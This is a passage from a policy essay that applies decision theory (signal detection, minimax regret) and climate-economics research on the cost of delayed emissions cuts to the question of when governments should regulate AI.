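Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, shows that the mild versions of both principles can come from a single calculation. He uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding when noisy evidence justifies action. A regulator can make two errors: restricting a harmless technology or permitting a harmful one. The regulator should restrict the technology if the evidence is at least R times as likely when it is harmful as when it is harmless, where

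R = (chance it is harmless / chance it is harmful) × (cost of wrongly restricting / cost of wrongly permitting).

In the worked example, the error costs are $10 billion and $40 billion a year. At even odds, R is 0.25, so the government should adopt the rule unless the evidence is more than four times as likely if AI is safe as it is if AI is unsafe.

If R is very low, the government would want to act whatever the evidence showed, in almost every case, so it has no reason to wait for a study. If R is very high, it would want to permit the technology on almost any evidence. In between, Kaivanto recommends that it wait and monitor. The width of this middle range depends on how well the evidence separates harmful technologies from harmless ones. The table assumes bell-shaped errors and treats a decision as settled if a study has less than a 1 percent chance of changing it. Accuracy is how often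 the study gives the right answer if its false-positive and false-negative rates are equal.

| Accuracy of the study | Act at once if R is below | Permit at once if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 69% | 0.06 | 17 |
| 84% | 0.001 | 770 |

With R at 0.25, the government should act at once if the best available study is 60 percent accurate, and wait and monitor if it is 69 or 84 percent accurate. Poor science is therefore a reason to decide now, based on the costs. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the science at all will call for a ban if their R is below 1 and for complete freedom if it is above 1, and no study will make them agree.

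The basic model has only one date, so it leaves out the cost of waiting. In the worked example, the 69 percent study is worth about $350 million a year. If the study takes a year to arrive and the rule is permanent, its present value is about $12 billion, less than the $15 billion of protection the country loses by waiting. The government should therefore act now, although the table puts it in the middle range. The 84 percent study is worth about $73 billion, so it justifies the wait. Kaivanto suggests including the value of later evidence in the error costs, which would help, but the regulator would then need to estimate that value too.

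The model handles harms from regulation well. Suppose the rule creates a new danger with an expected loss of $20 billion a year. The cost of wrongly restricting AI then rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, the cost of wrongly permitting it falls from $40 billion to $20 billion, and their ratio, R, rises from 0.25 to 1.5.

Kaivanto argues that regulatory sandboxes work because they limit the scale and duration of a trial, which keeps R in the middle range while the regulator learns. He doesn't think this extends to general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses and therefore estimate the error costs. He also expects interest groups to dispute every input. The worked example avoids both problems only because its numbers are invented.

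### What the government has to supply

Every criterion depends on a list of possible states, and adding one state can reverse the result. Suppose the new state is one in which AI is safe but the rule itself creates a 1 percent yearly chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, perhaps by leaving everyone dependent on one licensed model. In that state the total cost is $110 billion with the rule and nothing without it. Maximin and minimax regret then favour having no rule, however far-fetched the new state is. Under expected value, the government can give the new state a low probability. If the chance that AI is dangerous stays at 50 percent, the rule is still worth having as long as the new state's chance is below 15 percent.

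Minimax regret also depends on the list of options. Suppose an official proposes subsidising faster development, which would gain $60 billion a year if p is 0 and cost $200 billion if p is 1 percent. The government rejects the proposal because it has the largest regret, $140 billion. But the proposal's possible gain raises regret in the safe state to $60 billion without the rule and $70 billion with it, so the government now prefers no rule to the rule.

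| Criterion | What the government has to supply | A change that turns it against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The chance that p is 1% | A chance below 20% |
| Maximin | The states, and whether to compare expected losses or final outcomes | Comparing final outcomes |
| Minimax regret | The states and every option | Adding the subsidy |
| Ambiguity aversion | Several sets of probabilities, and the extra weight for the worse ones | A chance below 11%, with the odds doubled |
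| Signal detection | Prior odds, two error costs and the accuracy of the evidence | A sufficiently reassuring study |

Climate economists have already faced the problem of choosing which models to include. An early use of minimax regret assumed that one of six prominent climate models was correct. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 combinations from published models and compared policies by their largest regret across them. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that there is no justification for assuming that one of the six is right. It proposes including each model to some degree and adding a residual state for everything that nobody has modelled. This makes the gaps more explicit, but someone still has to choose the degrees and decide how bad the residual state might be. For AI, the residual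 state would have to cover most of the dangers that people worry about, since modellers have yet to agree on how to model even the ones they can describe.

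## What the climate debate teaches about waiting

Unlike analysts of AI, climate economists have working models in which they can start the same policy at two different dates and compare the results. They have used these models to estimate the cost of delay since the 1990s, and enough time has passed to see what people learned while they waited.

### Early cuts or late ones

By the mid-1990s, governments had promised to stabilise the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air but had not chosen a level. The concentration was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation and 354 in 1990. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, had sketched emission paths that would stabilise it at levels between 350 and 750 ppm. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric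 CO2 Concentrations*, objected that nobody had asked whether these paths were a realistic way to leave fossil fuels, and drew new ones with later cuts. On their path to 550 ppm, emissions rose for about forty years, from 7 billion tons of carbon a year to about 11 billion, before falling.

Supporters of later cuts gave four reasons. At a 5 percent discount rate, a dollar spent in twenty years costs only 38 cents today. Clean technology would improve in the meantime. Power stations could serve out their working lives. Oceans and forests would have longer to absorb carbon that people emitted early. But later cuts would also mean more warming in the interim. The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997) found that, until about 2050, a path to 550 ppm with late cuts would warm the planet more than a path to 750 ppm with earlier cuts.

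Michael Grubb, a British energy economist, thought the models behind this advice assumed that technology would get cheaper on its own. He argued that companies develop cheaper technology when they expect to sell it. The cost of wind power, for example, had fallen by two-thirds in the 1980s while California was creating a market for turbines. The late path also meant building as much new fossil-fuel equipment within a few decades as the whole world had at the time, and later scrapping it. If the world followed that path until 2020 and then learned that 450 ppm was the safe limit, it would have to replace more than two-thirds of its carbon-based infrastructure in thirty years.

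Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put this inertia into a model that finds the cheapest way to stay below a given concentration. The yearly cost of cutting emissions is proportional to

x² + D² × A²,

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the change in that share since the year before, and D is the number of years the energy system takes to change. The second term makes haste expensive. Cutting emissions by a fifth over twenty years instead of in one reduces the total of that term to a twentieth. They set D at 20 years, roughly the life of cars and power stations, or at 50, since roads and buildings last longer.

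In this model, starting cuts in 2020 instead of 1997 adds 25 to 72 percent to the cost of staying below 450 ppm, but only 2 to 10 percent to the cost of staying below 550 ppm. Without any cuts, concentrations would have passed 450 ppm in about 2030, before the slow-changing energy system could adjust, and 550 ppm in about 2065. Wigley and his co-authors were therefore nearly right about a 550 ppm limit, and Grubb was right about a 450 ppm one.

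Uncertainty about which limit applied favoured an early start. If the limit is equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm, and the world finds out which in 2020, the best cut by that year is 9 to 14 percent, compared with 3 to 7 percent if the limit is certain to be 550 ppm. Learning the limit later also increases the best early cut. With D at 50 and a 3 percent discount rate, the best cut by 2020 rises from 14 to 21 percent if the answer comes only in 2035.

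Grubb's argument about innovation has held up less well in models than his argument about inertia. Schwoon and Tol modeled both and found that learning by doing had a small, perhaps negative, effect on how much to cut emissions early.

Many people read the 1996 paper as advice to do nothing, although it warned against that reading. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) drew a more useful conclusion, that action and abatement are different. A government may be able to postpone cutting emissions, but because of inertia it may have to act at once to be able to cut them later.

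### What the estimates measure

The Council of Economic Advisers pooled the later research, collecting 16 studies with 106 pairs of model runs. The two runs in each pair had the same climate target but different start dates. The main regression used 58 pairs and controlled for how strict the target was and whether some countries started early. A decade of delay raised the cost of reaching the target by 41 percent, which became the widely quoted "approximately 40 percent". If meeting a target would cost 2 percent of output, a ten-year delay would raise the cost to about 2.8 percent. The figure excludes damage from warming, because both runs in a pair end at about the same climate.

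The estimate is 56 percent if the regression also allows for differences between models, and 24 percent for the loosest targets. The 58 pairs exclude every case in which the model could no longer reach the target after the delay, or could do so only at more than five times the original cost. The Council acknowledged that these exclusions probably lead it to understate the cost of delay.

Whether a late start can still succeed depends heavily on which technologies modellers assume will exist. In one comparison of ten models, three allowed for power stations that burn plant matter and bury the carbon, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Two of those three could still meet a 450 ppm target after a delay, while none of the other seven could.

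If a delayed policy is no stricter than the original, the world misses the target, and the cost of delay is the damage from extra warming. The Council used Nordhaus's estimates to put the added damage from 3°C of warming, rather than 2°C, at 0.9 percent of world output every year. Adding the full 0.9 percent to the 41 percent counts the same delay twice, because the 41 percent assumes the world still meets the target.

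*Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) estimates the welfare loss from delaying emissions cuts. It treats carbon in the air as a financial asset with a bad return, and cutting emissions as insurance. In its model, people learn more about how fragile the climate is at a handful of dates between 2015 and 2400. The model forbids any cuts in the first period, then calculates how much extra consumption people would need during that period to be as well off as under the best policy. The loss is about $1 trillion for a one-year delay, $24 trillion for five years and $100 trillion for ten. It grows roughly with the square of the delay, because a longer delay raises the yearly loss and makes it last longer.

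These figures depend on assumptions about catastrophe, including a planetary tipping point at 6°C that Daniel and his co-authors concede may be arbitrary. *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, a newer paper by the same three and Theo Moers, gives a much lower cost.

| Estimate | Delay | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha-Duong and colleagues | 1997 to 2020 | Extra cost of a fixed target | 2–10% for 550 ppm, 25–72% for 450 ppm |
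| Council of Economic Advisers | 10 years | Extra cost of a fixed target | 41% |
| Daniel and colleagues (2019) | 10 years | Loss of welfare | 23% of consumption in each year of delay |
| Daniel and colleagues, with Moers | 10 years | Loss of welfare | 4% of consumption in each year of delay |

The estimated welfare loss fell almost sixfold as a share of consumption, but in dollars it fell only from about $10 trillion to $3.6 trillion a year, because the newer figures imply yearly consumption of about $90 trillion instead of $40 trillion. Much the same team produced both estimates using much the same kind of model, yet the results differ widely. They are good evidence that delay is expensive, but poor evidence of how much it costs.

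The newer paper's result on partial action may be more useful. Cutting emissions by about 30 percent during the delay, roughly half the best rate, avoids about two-thirds of the loss. This requires a carbon price of $63 a ton, compared with about $190 for the best policy.

### What the world learned while it waited

Wigley and Grubb disagreed partly about what waiting would bring. Climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the most important unknown in climate science. A 1979 American report gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC used the same range in its 1997 paper and its 2013 assessment. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, gives the current likely range as 2.5 to 4°C. Research took about forty years to halve the width of the range, and nearly all of the narrowing came after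 2013.

A government that waited for this answer would also have learned little of use for its next decision. Sanderson and O'Neill found that the cheapest speed of decarbonisation, once it starts, depends little on climate sensitivity, and that the length of the delay matters more. On a path to 2°C that began in 1980, annual costs would have taken fifty years to reach 3 percent of world output. On one that began in 2020, they take five years.

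Knowledge about clean energy came much faster, and much of it came from deployment. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of MIT attributed about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market. This supports Grubb, since cheap solar power would have arrived later if every government had waited for it.

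Estimates of climate damage have risen, but they remain unstable. Nordhaus's best carbon price for 2015 was $35 per ton of carbon, or about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024) cites a 2022 estimate of $185 for the damage done by one more ton. It also notes that the best policy in Nordhaus's model used to allow more warming than the 2015 Paris Agreement, and that updated damages and discounting made the model consistent with 1.5°C. Part of the change therefore comes from a different view of how much the future matters, not from new facts about the climate.

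In 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz estimated in *Nature* that past emissions had committed the world to losing 19 percent of its income by mid-century, and a network of central banks used their work in its climate scenarios. Other economists found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. The corrected figure was about 17 percent, with wider uncertainty. The error hardly changed the case for cutting emissions, but anyone who had used the original figure to calculate the cost of a year's delay would have had a precise answer with weak support.

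Adjusting climate plans to bad news costs more when the news comes late. *Adjusting 1.5 degree C climate change mitigation pathways in light of adverse new information* modelled several disappointments at once, such as slow growth in carbon capture. If the world adjusts its plans in 2025, the carbon price needed in 2030 is $1,362 a ton, compared with $850 if it had assumed the bad news from the start of 2023.

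### Fast learning and slow change

Some of these results favour waiting, and others favour early action. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) supports Pindyck's result that uncertainty about the costs of pollution is a reason to adopt a policy later. But the Council of Economic Advisers gives an example in which uncertainty is a reason to act sooner. If a disaster is certain to begin at 3°C, the cheapest policy stops just short of 3°C. If the threshold is uncertain and 3°C is only its average, that policy runs a large risk of crossing it, so a sensible government cuts emissions sooner. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) similarly reports that greater risk aversion always raises the right carbon price when there is a risk of tipping.

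Scheidegger explains that waiting can be the best policy when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is worth more when people learn slowly and a tipping point may come soon. He cites a 2023 model by Friedl and co-authors in which observing temperatures settles most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity within about ten years, compared with decades or centuries in older models. The prospect of learning roughly halves the right carbon price if the true sensitivity is moderate, but barely changes it if the sensitivity is very high.

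The worked example shows the same pattern. Suppose again that p is equally likely to be 0 or 1 percent and that nobody can repeal the rule. While the government waits to learn p, the technology has some chance each year of spreading beyond control, after which a new rule would achieve nothing. A rule already in force would prevent the spread. The table gives the gain from waiting, compared with adopting the rule now, in billions of dollars at a 3 percent discount rate.

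| Years until the government learns p | No chance of losing control | 2% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +152 | +138 | +18 |
| 5 | +77 | +20 | −321 |
| 10 | −4 | −98 | −460 |

A government that will know the answer in a year can reasonably wait unless the chance of losing control is above about 23 percent a year. If finding the answer takes five years, the limit is about 2.8 percent a year.

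### Carbon and AI compared

Carbon and AI capability both accumulate. A month's delay in cutting emissions adds only a month's carbon, but AI capability can build up for years without a catastrophe and then cross a dangerous threshold. AI therefore resembles a climate with an unknown tipping point more than the smoothly changing climate of the early models. Grubb's worry about stranded equipment applies mostly to businesses that depend on AI, since a company can switch off a model it hosts much faster than a country can replace its power stations.

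The Council's method can't yet work for AI. It needs a target that everyone can state in the same units and a model that links the target to policy. A concentration of 450 ppm gives a better than two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, and scientists can explain why. The nearest equivalent for AI is the monthly hazard ceiling in Gan's model, which rests on numbers offered only as examples. We therefore can't infer anything about the cost of delaying AI rules from the climate estimate of forty percent per decade. Even a good physical model would leave the size of the losses in dispute, as the retraction of a climate damage study shows.

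Inertia matters as much for AI as for climate, but more of it is in government. Delay was expensive under a 450 ppm limit because the world would reach the limit before the energy system could change. If a law takes four years, as the EU's duties on the makers of general-purpose models did, and dangerous models are three years away, a government that starts late faces a similar problem. If the models are fifteen years away, its position is closer to the 550 ppm case, and waiting a year or two does little harm.

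Most of the 1996 reasons for delaying emissions cuts are weak for AI. At a 5 percent discount rate, delaying a cost by two years saves only 9 cents on the dollar, compared with 62 cents over twenty years. Natural processes absorb some carbon dioxide, but they don't remove published model weights from circulation. The prospect of better technology is a stronger reason to wait, since tests for dangerous abilities may well become cheaper and more accurate. But the solar record suggests that somebody has to create the demand for that technology. A duty to test models might create demand for evaluators, as California did for turbine makers, although Schwoon and Tol's result is a reason not to rely on that effect to justify an early rule.

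The benefits of the regulated activity are a stronger reason to delay regulation for AI than for carbon. A solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant, so the main cost of climate policy is the difference in price, which has shrunk. Nothing yet replaces the medicines or output that a more capable AI model might provide. This reason for delay applies more to a pause in AI development than to rules about how companies build and guard their models, which are more like switching from coal to solar power because they could preserve the benefits.

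A country that cuts emissions alone bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Partial participation still helped in the studies the Council reviewed. In one, a ten-year delay by every country raised costs by 50 to 700 percent, but if industrialised countries started on time, the increase was between zero and about 200 percent. With AI, a few companies in a few countries build the leading models, so one government can address much of the risk by itself, though rivals abroad reduce what its rule achieves. If those rivals account for two-fifths of the risk in the worked example and the rule halves only the rest, it cuts p by 30 percent, and the break-even probability rises from 0.2 to 0.33 percent a year. The rule would achieve even less if development also moved to less careful countries.

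The history of climate research gives a government little reason to wait for more evidence about AI. Laboratories can test a model in weeks, far faster than anyone can observe a century of warming. But climate sensitivity is a fixed number, so forty years of research on it accumulated, whereas findings about one generation of AI models soon go out of date. Waiting would be a good policy if the government could soon learn something that remained true of later models.

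Two practices from climate economics would improve estimates of the cost of delaying AI governance. Analysts should report how often delay makes a policy's goal unreachable, instead of averaging only the cases that succeed. They should also estimate the cost of preparation separately from the cost of restriction, since early work on technology made later emissions cuts much cheaper.
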